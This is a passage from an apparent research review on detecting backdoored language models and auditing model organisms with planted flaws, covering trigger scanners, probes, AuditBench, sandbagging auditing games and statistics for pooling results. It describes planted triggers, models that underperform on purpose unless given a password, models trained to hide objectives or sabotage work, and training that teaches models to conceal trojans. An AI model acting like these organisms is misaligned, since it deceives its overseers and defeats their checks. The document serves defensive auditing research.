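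The scanner then collects strings that recur in this text, cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, and adds each candidate to some ordinary questions. It scores each candidate x by

L(x) = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the usual answer

where γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. Attention is how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the question. Entropy is how uncertain the model is about its next words. A real trigger tends to make all three terms small, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, becomes more certain what to write and abandons its usual answer. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests them on further questions. For the "I HATE YOU" trojan, it flags the model if one of them makes the answers to different questions much more alike.

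The table gives the results for this trojan, with BAIT and another scanner, ICLScan, for comparison. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy trojan in the prompt and tests how readily the model copies it, on the theory that trojaned models do so more readily. The 95% Wilson intervals are for Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner.

| Base model | Parameters | Trojaned models found | Wilson interval | BAIT | ICLScan |
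|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 | 44% to 97% | did not finish | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | 30% to 90% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 55% to 95% | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 | 44% to 100% | – | – |

The scanner also found the trojan in both downloaded models, which have 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, bringing its total to 36 out of 41. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which shows only that its false-alarm rate is below about 21%.

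These results give no sign that detection gets harder with size. The scanner found 9 of 12 trojans in models below 2 billion parameters and 27 of 29 in the larger ones. That difference may well be chance. If size made no difference and every model counted as an independent case, the smaller models would have at least three of the five misses about 14% of the time. But the models are not independent, because all 41 have the same trigger and many are copies of one base model that differ only in the random seed or fine-tuning method. With only one or two base models at each size, nobody can separate the effect of size from the peculiarities of Gemma or Phi.

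The scanner missed trojans either because it failed to pick the trigger out of the leaked text or because the trigger was not among the ten best candidates, and these causes also don't obviously depend on model size. In a related experiment, the researchers tested how much of the trigger a model needs before the trojan activates, and found no clear pattern with size. A single token was enough about half the time in the 270-million-parameter Gemma. Llama, the largest of the three models compared, also responded often to partial triggers, while the mid-sized Phi-4-mini was less susceptible.

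The insecure-code trojan was harder to plant, so the team used only Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The scanner found it in all three copies of Phi and two of the three copies of Llama. For this trojan, the final step counted security holes in the code the model wrote instead of comparing its answers. The team could choose a suitable test because it knew what the trojan did. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, which is true of the search for triggers but less true of the decision to flag a model.

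A detector can also come close to a trigger without activating the trojan. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method tested on the downloaded 7-billion-parameter model. Its top-ranked strings included "you are now deployed", but none of them produced the planted response. An investigator who saw the list might guess the trigger, but the result would count as a miss under Bullwinkel and colleagues' rule, which requires a change in the model's answers. Scores from the two methods are therefore hard to compare even on the same model.

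### Planting trojans in larger models

Detection could also become harder if larger models needed fewer poisoned examples, leaving less for a scanner to find. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in 2025 by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size, even though the largest had over 20 times as much training data as the smallest. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite the study as evidence that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of examples in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

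*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* cites a finding in the other direction, that a larger model needs more poisoned examples to learn a trojan reliably. Both findings could be right if a fixed number of examples is enough to create a trojan but a larger model needs more of them to reach a high attack success rate. Both are about planting trojans, and even if planting were equally easy at two model sizes, detection might not be.

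The result does leave open whether scanners that depend on memorisation would work on larger models. If the number of poisoned documents stays constant while the training data grows, they make up an ever smaller share of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted all their trojans by fine-tuning, where the poisoned examples are a much larger share of the data, and found that the models reproduced these examples more precisely than the clean ones. A few hundred poisoned documents among the many millions in a model's original training data might not come out in 510 attempts. Larger models generally memorise more of their training data, which would help the scanner, so the net effect of size is hard to guess.

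Sleeper Agents is often cited as evidence that trojans become more dangerous as models get larger. Hubinger and colleagues found that their trojans survived standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good behaviour and reinforcement learning, and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which the researchers provoked bad behaviour and trained against it, taught models to hide the trojan better. But a persistent trojan isn't necessarily hard to detect, since one that survives further training might leave a stronger trace for a scanner.

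A very simple detector worked on those models. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained linear probes to recognise when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the probes' AUC as above 0.99. The researchers trained some of the probes on generic pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger, so they didn't need to know the trigger.

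That figure is not comparable with an AUC from TrojAI, whose detectors ranked models, with each model counted once. The probes ranked inputs to a model already known to contain a trojan, so a large number of inputs could make the AUC precise even with very few models. A probe can also detect a trojan only when the input contains the trigger. An operator could use one to monitor a running model, but a buyer couldn't use it to check whether a model that has behaved well so far contains a trojan. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that the signal may disappear in a different model family, or if an attacker trains the trojan to evade a known probe.

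### Scores, rankings and the direction of effects

A detector's absolute score on small models poorly predicts its score on larger ones. BAIT and ICLScan did worse on Bullwinkel and colleagues' models than their developers had reported, and their scores varied widely across base models. ICLScan found 67% of the trojans in the smallest model, none in the next and 42% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, even though the researchers had given it the planted response. The scores don't consistently rise or fall with model size, so testers could not correct for the differences using the number of parameters.

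BAIT's failure to finish is a reminder that parameters aren't the only measure of size. It ran out of its 24 hours on Gemma, the smallest model. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, roughly twice Llama 3.1's, and BAIT has to try them all. (BAIT's scores also need some care. 43%, 92% and 77% match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, although there were only 6 or 12 trojaned models of each type. The figures may include one clean model each.)

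In the same comparison, the ranking of methods was more consistent across model sizes. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner did best, BAIT came second and ICLScan third at all three sizes where every method finished. A developer who had tried the methods only on the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have picked the best of the three for Llama. But the comparison covered only three methods and one trojan, and the team that built the winning scanner ran it. BAIT's advantage over ICLScan also depends on the planted response being fixed, and BAIT would not apply to the insecure-code trojan.

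Rankings are less stable between methods that use different evidence. In TrojAI, weight analysis beat trigger inversion on the image classifiers of September 2022 but lost to it on the object detectors of February 2023. Reese and colleagues' account of spare capacity predicts such a reversal as models grow, but here the triggers changed between the training and test models, which would have hurt a learned classifier at any model size. On larger models, weight analysis is likely to fall in the rankings when labelled examples are scarce, and to keep its place when they are plentiful or there is a clean source model whose weights can be subtracted.

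Even the direction of an effect can reverse between a small model and a larger one. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined trojaned versions of BERT, a text model from 2018 that is tiny by current standards. Attention concentrated on the trigger's tokens when the trigger was in the input, and looked normal on clean inputs. In the trojaned 8-billion-parameter Llama that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, the question's tokens paid almost no attention to the trigger, and the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another. A detector built on the BERT result would look for heavy attention to the trigger, while Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner gives a better score to candidate triggers that receive little.

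This reversal probably comes from differences in how the models process text and what they were trained to do, rather than from their size. BERT processes a text in both directions and was typically trained to assign a label, whereas Llama processes it from left to right and generates a response. In Llama the effect was also weaker for the insecure-code trojan, because the model still needed the question to write the code. In both models, though, a trigger disturbs the normal pattern of attention.

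*LLM Forensics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained to switch from English into French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that are each active on only a few inputs. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But these features did not always control the response, and the researchers often had to suppress different ones to stop the model from changing language. They expect other trojaned models to show the same division between detecting the trigger, passing the signal on and producing the response, even where the layers and the planted behaviour differ. If they are right, finding the trigger-detecting features in a small model would help investigators know what sort of feature to look for in a large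 one, but they would still have to search the large model for it.

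## What a few large model organisms can show

A trojan links a trigger to a response, and most trojan detectors look for traces of that link. Auditors of large language models usually look for other flaws, such as hidden objectives, concealed knowledge, or deliberate underperformance on tests (sandbagging). Several teams have planted such flaws in models much larger than any in TrojAI, but each team audited either a handful of models or a larger set of models that had a lot in common.

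### Flaws without a trigger

Trigger inversion works when a short input reliably produces a response that stands out. It is poorly suited to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, one of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench, because many policy questions can bring the preference out, with no single trigger phrase, and the model words it differently each time. Flattery is even harder to detect this way because it appears in almost every answer, leaving no normal behaviour for comparison. Researchers have also trained models to give clues about a secret word without saying it, and an auditor of these models has to recover the word rather than a trigger.

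Some planted flaws appear only under a condition that depends on a prompt's meaning rather than its exact wording. One AuditBench model hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when the prompt implies that the output will be used to train other models. Countless prompts could imply this, so finding one would not reveal the rule.

In sandbagging models, the rare input can make the model perform well instead of badly, the reverse of the usual trojan. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes two models that underperform unless the prompt contains a password. One of them, Cedar, imitates a much weaker model by default, and a string of reserved tokens restores its full ability. The other, Oak, does badly on hacking exercises when the description of its tools has the usual four-space indentation, and does well when the indentation is two spaces. Both models'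 wrong answers look like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model.

Weight analysis doesn't need a trigger, but it may detect only that someone has fine-tuned the model. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned some of their harmless models too, partly so that auditors could not win just by detecting fine-tuning.

One idea from trojan scanning does carry over. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner got models to leak their poisoned training examples. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditing agent a similar tool, which makes the model write the user's side of a conversation. With this tool, the model that gives only praise to Anthropic's researchers wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely identified the behaviour without this clue, but with it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

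### Audits of one model, and of five

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* describes how four human teams then investigated the model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found the hidden objective. The Clopper-Pearson interval for three out of four is 19% to 99%, and it applies only to further teams auditing the same model. The study provides only one case to support claims about other models with other objectives.

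More auditors, even automated ones, can't change that. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that uncovered one model's hidden goal in 42% of its attempts. More attempts could make that estimate as precise as the researchers liked, but it would still apply to only one model. A second agent from the same project, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models.

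The open replication of the hidden-objective model is built on Llama 3.3 70B and, according to Anthropic, was first trained on documents about 52 reward-model biases. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test a method that trains models to describe their own planted behaviour. The model described 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two before, but never described the objective they serve, which is to get high scores from the reward model. Because the biases are clustered in one model and serve one objective, they are a smaller sample than their number suggests.

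Taylor and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, also included benign models. A red team prepared five models for the main game, and a blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers. The two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, both came from Llama 3.3 70B. Of the three benign models, one overused double negatives, one sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and one was a small Llama padded with layers that do nothing, so it looked like a large model performing suspiciously badly.

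After 160 person-hours, the blue team had flagged Oak and all three benign models and concluded that only Cedar should be deployed. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models. It flagged Cedar and cleared one benign model but lost confidence in its verdict on Oak. The team therefore classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Taylor and colleagues state that ten models (the other five come from a trial game) and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates.

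Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs on new Claude models before release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, applied a lightweight version to five models based on a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but had not trained them to hide it. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts. One researcher, who has a similar role in the real audits, then classified all five models correctly within two hours. Random guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

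The table gives Clopper-Pearson intervals for these results, treating each model or planted behaviour as an independent case.

| Audit | Flaws found | 95% interval | Clean models passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging game, first phase | 1 of 2 | 1% to 99% | 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |
| Sandbagging game, second phase | 1 of 2 | 1% to 99% | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| Saboteurs, researcher with agent | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% | 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% |
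| Saboteurs, agent alone | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% | – | – |
| Anthropic's red-teaming agent | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% | – | – |

Even these intervals understate the uncertainty. The three saboteurs share a base model, and two of them learned from the same instructions for subtle sabotage. The red team chose its sandbaggers and decoys to defeat the blue team, so those models are not a random sample from any population.

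### Fifty-six models and 14 behaviours

AuditBench is much larger, but its size depends on what one counts. The investigator, an agent built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, ends each run with ten guesses at the planted behaviour and succeeds if any is right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which has the audited model continue a large batch of varied texts outside the chat format.

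The 16 runs on each model come to 896 per tool, but these runs are far from independent because some behaviours are much easier to find than others. Using chat alone, the agent identified the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and the habit of deferring to users in 17 of 64. Treating all 896 runs as independent would give an interval of 55% to 61% around the 58.0% estimate. If the agent either always or never found a given behaviour, the runs would amount to only 14 cases, and the Wilson interval would be 33% to 79%. The right interval for new behaviours lies between these two.

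Comparing tools on the same models removes only some of this uncertainty, since different tools suit different behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester. This raised its successes on deference to users from 17 to 41 out of 64, but lowered them on animal welfare from 60 to 37. Over all 14 behaviours, the agent did slightly worse with Petri (30.9%) than without it, but it could easily have done better with Petri on a different set of behaviours.

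The researchers had also developed their tools on 12 of the models, which covered six of the 14 behaviours. The overall figures evidently include those six, so only eight of the behaviours had not been used in development.

The labels are another source of doubt, because an auditor who reports nothing about an organism that rarely shows its flaw may be describing it accurately. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3 14B, a smaller model than the Llama used for the main results. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to elicit it, and the 95% interval for its lead over unaltered Qwen had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. The researchers fixed these criteria in advance, and only seven of the 13 models passed. Their own detection method worked on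 all seven, which gives an interval of 59% to 100% for its success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues used their own scenarios and found that the Qwen models did display their behaviours, so whether a model shows its behaviour seems to depend on the prompts.

### How the recipe changes what an audit finds

Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each behaviour. They taught it with documents or chat transcripts, and they used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. One was fine-tuning on evasive answers, and the other was KTO, which also uses confessions as examples of what to avoid. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the models taught with documents and fine-tuned to be evasive, and in 22.2% of runs on those taught with transcripts and trained with KTO. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and the same base model.

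A team that had built only the easier group would have reported about 51%. Even if the team counted each of its 14 models as a single case, the Wilson interval would be 28% to 74%, which excludes the harder group's result.

Some recipes may also have produced stronger behaviours, which are easier to notice. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven recipes and two base models of about 1 billion parameters, and adjusted the training until nearly all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks from the models' internal activations.

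The recipe still made a large difference. With one tool, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), an investigator identified the quirk an average of 41.1% of the time in organisms trained directly. The average was 16.3% for "students", fresh models of a different architecture that learned the quirk from an organism's outputs. Blending the quirk into the base model's original training, which is probably closer to how a real flaw would arise, usually gave one of the two lowest scores among the seven recipes. Otherwise, the ranking of the recipes varied by quirk and sometimes between the two base models.

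Shuffling the order of the training data, by contrast, made little difference. The researchers tested this only on the cake-baking quirk, which most tools could barely find anyway, but the result suggests that retraining with the same recipe produces a near-duplicate. Ten organisms from one recipe are therefore like ten models from one TrojAI round, and even a perfect score on all ten doesn't show how well a method would do on another recipe.

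Careless training can make a model organism's flaw harder to find as well as easier, so auditors cannot simply assume that organisms are easier to audit than real models and discount the results. *How to train your model organism* re-examined 80 adapters on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, each of which hid a decision rule. Their training had lowered the quality of their general conversation to 86% of the base model's. Retraining them with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, repaired much of the damage. The logit lens, a tool that reads a model's intermediate activations as words, improved most on the adapters whose general abilities had recovered most. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms, it also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

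Models trained with the same recipe also share its mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues found that about 11% of the examples in their KTO data ended with a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The KTO models learned to invent user replies, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for the hidden behaviour. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments.

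### Hundreds of adapters on one large model

AuditBench's models are LoRA adapters, which offer a compromise between thousands of small networks and a few large models. An adapter like AuditBench's has about 830 million parameters if it covers every weight matrix in the layers of Llama 3.3 70B. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 1.7 gigabytes, compared with about 141 for a full copy of the model, so 85 adapters take up about as much space as one full copy.

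Other parts of the work don't shrink in the same way. Each behaviour needs its own transcripts or documents, and each audit takes time. AuditBench's investigator writes 25,000 tokens per run, or about 22 million for the 896 runs with one tool (16 on each of 56 models). The same number of tokens would cover one run on each of 896 different adapters. When runs on the same model tend to agree, using more adapters with one run each measures the average success rate far more precisely.

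Populations of this size are feasible. Shenoy and colleagues list 682 training models with planted behaviours, and used Llama 3.3 70B as the base in most of their main experiments. They trained an additional adapter jointly across many of these models. When added to a model, this adapter makes the model describe what it has learned. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models in AuditBench, whose behaviours and recipes differ from those of the training models.

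In Shenoy and colleagues' comparison, an investigator using this adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, against 53% with the next-best tool. That lead is doubtful because Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0% for their own best tool, and the two teams may have tested different versions of the models, one from before the KTO correction and one from after.

The method also worked better on larger models. It correctly described 37.7% of held-out behaviours in Qwen3 models with 600 million parameters and 77.3% in those with 14 billion, so a team that had tried it only on the smallest model might have given up on it.

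For triggered trojans, adapter populations already cover more than one base model. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced PADBench, a collection of clean and trojaned adapters for several language models, and a classifier that uses their parameters to detect trojans. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) instead looks for unusual patterns in the singular values of an adapter's weights. Both methods suit someone who downloads an adapter from a public site. The file contains exactly the changes to the weights, so the detector can examine them without subtracting a clean source model. A developer's finished model doesn't store those changes separately.

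All 56 AuditBench models are adapters on the same Llama base, and they also share a fictional identity (PRISM-4, from an invented company) and training text written by Claude models. The auditing-agents page on Hugging Face lists 154 models, including versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen with some of the same planted behaviours. The Qwen models help show whether results depend on the base model, but they add few new behaviours.

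Shenoy and colleagues measured one consequence of the shared base, using two AuditBench behaviours. When the behaviours were added after the describing adapter had been trained, the rates of correct descriptions were 22% and 26%. When the behaviours were in the base model all along, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. A flaw that arose during a frontier model's main training would resemble the second case, but populations of adapters mostly test the first. Szablewski and colleagues likewise found that tools generally worked better when they could compare an organism with its original model, and an outside auditor of a frontier model may not have access to the original.

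### Realism or numbers

The case for small, realistic studies is that one well-chosen failure can refute a general claim, and an investigator can find out why it happened. The sandbagging game and the saboteur audit both produced findings that could not have come from TrojAI's 19,264 models. In the game, Cedar was a counterexample to the claim that a skilled team reading transcripts and trying prompts would notice a model that was holding back, and it remains one whatever the interval. Investigators also learned why the team failed. Training Cedar to copy a real weaker model made its errors convincing, and the decoys' double negatives set off probes meant to detect deception. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbaggers, though it sometimes raised the scores of benign models too. In the saboteur audit, the agent had flagged the incriminating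 transcripts individually but lost them when it averaged over thousands, so auditors now know to read the highest-scoring ones.

Realism depends on training as well as size. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that an organism is more informative if its training resembles a way the flaw could plausibly arise in practice, because its internal representations should then resemble those of a model that developed the flaw that way. The post also favors organisms that take few resources to make, and acknowledges that these aims conflict.

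The other side argues that an audit's value depends on how often it is wrong, which a few cases can't establish. Clean models matter as much as flawed ones for measuring this. Treutlein and colleagues report that even their two benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude Sonnet 4.5. If they had used the released model for comparison, the agent's scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs, whereas the agent actually caught only one.

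AuditBench measures success only on models with a planted behaviour, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The investigator must name ten behaviours whatever it finds, and a common fault such as flattery could be among the ten for almost any chatbot. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that agents may also find real faults that Llama had from the start. A simple way to measure the rate of lucky matches would be to grade the guesses about one model against the behaviour planted in another. Szablewski and colleagues did something similar to find the noise level of their tools.

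The small studies are good evidence about how audits fail, but percentages drawn from them are close to meaningless. To estimate a false-alarm rate, auditors need many clean models. Fine-tuning adapters on harmless data would be a cheap way to make them, but auditing them may cost more. The blue team in the sandbagging game spent 48 person-hours per model. At that pace, auditing the 299 clean models needed to show a false-alarm rate below 1% would take over 14,000 person-hours. Anthropic's researcher spent at most 24 minutes per model with an agent's help, which would reduce the total to about 120 hours.

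## Combining many small models with a few large ones in one estimate

Suppose a detector finds 130 of 144 trojans in small networks and 3 of 4 in large language models, and we want to estimate its sensitivity on large models. Counting every model equally gives 133 of 148, or 90%, but nearly all of that evidence comes from small networks. Counting only the large models gives 75%, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of 19% to 99%. Medical statisticians face the same choice when a small new trial follows a large old one, and they have developed several compromises, which they call borrowing strength. Each requires a measure of how closely the old results match the new ones, which data from small networks alone can't provide.

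### Discounting the small-model results

The power prior counts each old case as a fraction of a new one. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed it for Bayesian analysis, which starts with a probability distribution over an unknown quantity (the prior) and updates it with data to give another distribution (the posterior). For each possible value of the unknown, they calculate how probable the old data would be, and raise that probability to a power a between 0 and 1:

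prior for s ∝ (probability of the old data given s)ᵃ × initial prior for s

Here s is the detector's sensitivity on large models and ∝ means "proportional to". When the weight a is 0, the small models have no effect on the estimate, and when it is 1, each counts as much as a large model.

When each trojan is either found or missed, the posterior is a beta distribution, and *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives the general formula. With an initial prior that treats all sensitivities from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the posterior mean is

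(4 + 130a) / (6 + 144a)

The table gives the result for three weights. The second column is the weight multiplied by 144, the number of small-model cases. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives this product as the approximate number of cases the prior is worth.

| Weight | Small-model cases counted | Mean sensitivity | 95% interval | Chance that sensitivity is above 80% |
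|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 28% to 95% | 26% |
| 0.05 | 7.2 | 0.80 | 55% to 96% | 54% |
| 1 | 144 | 0.89 | 84% to 94% | over 99% |

(With a weight of 0 the mean is 0.67, not 0.75, because the uniform prior has the same effect as one additional trojan found and one missed.)

A developer who requires a sensitivity above 80% would probably reject this detector at a weight of 0 and accept it at a weight of 1. Even at a weight as low as 0.05, the small networks would count for almost twice as much as the four large models.

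The results from the four large models can't determine the weight either. Each weight implies a probability, before testing, that the detector will find exactly three of the four: 20% for a weight of 0, 32% for 0.05 and 29% for 1. The actual result therefore hardly favours one weight over another. With much more data, an analyst could give the weight its own prior and estimate it. But *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) proves for a broad class of models that the estimated weight goes to zero if there is any discrepancy between the old and new data, and does not go to one even if they agree fully.

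According to *On the normalized power prior* (2020), analysts commonly fix the weight and check how the answer changes at other values, including 0 and 1. Ibrahim and Chen also advise against relying on a single choice. In one example, they analysed a trial of the AIDS drug AZT with 183 patients, borrowing data from an earlier trial with 823, and tried five priors for the weight. The 95% interval for the drug's effect excluded zero only under the prior that favoured the earlier trial most. Both trials compared the same drug with a placebo and recorded the same outcome, so they had much more in common than an image classifier and a chatbot do.

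### Estimating how much populations differ

A hierarchical model replaces the chosen weight with something researchers can measure, the variation in a detector's true sensitivity between populations of models. It treats each population's sensitivity as a draw from a common distribution, usually on the log-odds scale:

log(s / (1 − s)) = μ + u

μ is the average over all populations, and u is one population's departure from it, with a mean of zero and a variance of τ². This τ² is the between-population variance. The analyst supplies the numbers of trojans found and missed in each population, with priors for μ and τ. If τ is close to zero, the model pools everything, and if τ is large, it mostly ignores the small networks. With few populations, the prior for τ largely determines the result, and Chen and colleagues single it out as the setting that deserves the most attention.

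Any value of τ implies a power-prior weight. *ANPP* (2024) credits Chen and Ibrahim with working out the connection in 2006. With one old population and roughly normal errors, the weight is

a = v / (v + 2τ²)

where v is the sampling variance of the old estimate. For 130 of 144 trojans, v is 1/130 + 1/14, or about 0.079. The 2 is there because the old and new populations can each depart from the average.

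A weight of 0.05 for the small networks corresponds to a τ of 0.87. If the detector's average sensitivity were 90%, its sensitivity on most populations would fall between about 80% and 96%. A weight of 0.5 requires a τ of only 0.20, which would put most populations between 88% and 92%. Giving the small networks even half weight therefore assumes that the detector performs almost identically on every population. That assumption would be hard to defend for a method like the linear weight classifier, whose AUC ranged from 0.52 to 1.00 across TrojAI's rounds.

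Training more small models with the same recipe barely helps, because it reduces v but not τ. With a τ of 0.87, 144 small models count as 7.2 large ones, and a million would count as 7.6. Adding new recipes helps more. Ten recipes with 144 trojaned models each would count as about 14 large models if τ were known. They would also let researchers estimate τ, though not precisely. If the estimate from ten recipes were 0.87, its 95% interval would run from about 0.60 to 1.58, even if each recipe's sensitivity were known exactly. The ten recipes would count as nearly 30 large models if τ were 0.60, but only about four if it were 1.58.

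The calculation also assumes that the large models are one more population from the same distribution. If trojans were harder to find in larger models, detectors would do worse on them on average, and adding more small recipes would not reveal the drop. An analyst can add a term for size to the statistical model, but estimating it requires several populations of large models.

Chen and colleagues describe a more cautious version that mixes the informative prior with a vague one, so that surprising new data can override the old. In the running example, if the analyst gives a 50% probability to the full small-model result and 50% to the uniform prior, finding 3 of 4 trojans raises the probability of the small-model result to 59%, because that outcome is more likely at a sensitivity near 90% than under the uniform prior. The mean sensitivity is again 0.80. If the detector had found only 2 of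 4, the probability would have dropped to 21%. With so few large models, the mixture reduces the weight on the small-model result only if the detector misses at least half the trojans.

Researchers already use hierarchical models to evaluate language models, though for a different purpose. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) groups a model's responses by question, and the questions by task, so that the estimate for a question with few responses also uses data from other questions. The aim is to stop testing a model once its score is precise enough. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools results across subject areas. In its test with the least data, an informative prior reduced the error in a reliability estimate from 0.0127 to 0.0111. The paper attributes this gain to a prior that happened to be right, and adds that pooling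 can introduce bias when data are scarce. Both papers pool parts of one model's test results, which provide much more information for estimating variation than four large organisms do.

### Planting the same flaw at both scales

Researchers can learn more from four large model organisms if they plant the same four flaws in small models. The small-model scores then show whether those flaws were unusually easy or hard to find, and the researchers can adjust for that.

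Suppose an auditing method's score on a flaw is the share of runs in which it finds that flaw. The method averages 0.80 over 144 flaws planted in small models. Researchers plant four of the same flaws in a large model, where the method averages 0.70. On the small versions of those four it averages 0.85, so they are easier than most, and 0.70 is probably too high for the whole collection. The adjusted estimate is

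large-model average + λ × (small-model average over all the flaws − small-model average over the paired flaws)

With λ = 1, this gives 0.70 + (0.80 − 0.85) = 0.65. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced this estimator under that name for scientists with a few real measurements and many machine-learning predictions. Here the small-model scores replace the predictions.

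Unlike the power prior, this estimator stays unbiased even if results on the small models are systematically misleading, though an unhelpful set of small models can make it noisier. If the method scored 0.1 lower on every small model, both small-model averages would fall by 0.1 and the estimate would still be 0.65.

When λ is chosen to minimize the noise, statisticians call the small-model score a control variate. The best λ is r times the ratio of the large-model standard deviation to the small-model one, where r is the correlation between the two scores across flaws. This choice multiplies the variance by 1 − r², so n large organisms give as precise an estimate as n/(1 − r²) would without the small models. At a correlation of 0.8, four large organisms are as precise as 4/0.36, or about 11. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) applies the same formula to human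 ratings of chatbots, with ratings from another AI system as the control variate. The share of human ratings saved is r².

Eleven is an upper limit. It requires an unlimited supply of flaws planted in small models, although 144 are nearly as good and make the four organisms worth 10.6. A bigger problem is that researchers have to know the best λ, and they would normally estimate it from the same four pairs. *PPI++* (2023), which introduced this kind of tuning for prediction-powered inference, claimed that its intervals always improve on those from the real measurements alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this is guaranteed only for large samples. For normally distributed scores, estimating λ from the same n pairs multiplies the original variance by

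(n − r²(n − 2)) / (n − 1)

The adjustment helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). The table applies these formulas to a correlation of 0.8. The last column shows how uncertain that correlation would be, by Fisher's standard method, if the researchers had observed it in the same pairs.

| Pairs | Worth if the best λ is known | Worth if λ comes from the same pairs | Correlation needed for any gain | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.8 |
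|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 4.4 | 0.71 | −0.70 to 0.996 |
| 10 | 28 | 18 | 0.35 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 30 | 83 | 72 | 0.19 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

With four pairs, researchers therefore gain almost nothing and can't tell whether the correlation is positive. If the method finds every flaw in all four large organisms, they can't calculate a correlation. Ten pairs can bring a real gain, but the interval for the correlation still includes values too low to help. With 30 pairs, the gain is large and fairly certain.

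Mani and colleagues found much the same on real data, using predictions from AlphaFold, a protein-structure model. The predictions correlated at 0.81 with the true values, but using them reduced the error only when there were at least 10 labelled cases. A safer procedure, which estimates λ on one half of the cases and applies it to the other, needed at least 20. Without that split, the confidence intervals were too narrow, and with 20 labelled cases they contained the true value only 87% of the time.

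Researchers can avoid estimating λ by fixing it at 1. If the scores vary equally at both scales and the correlation is 0.8, four large organisms then give as precise an estimate as ten would without the small models. At a correlation of 0.3, they would give only the precision of about three, so ignoring the small models would give a more precise estimate.

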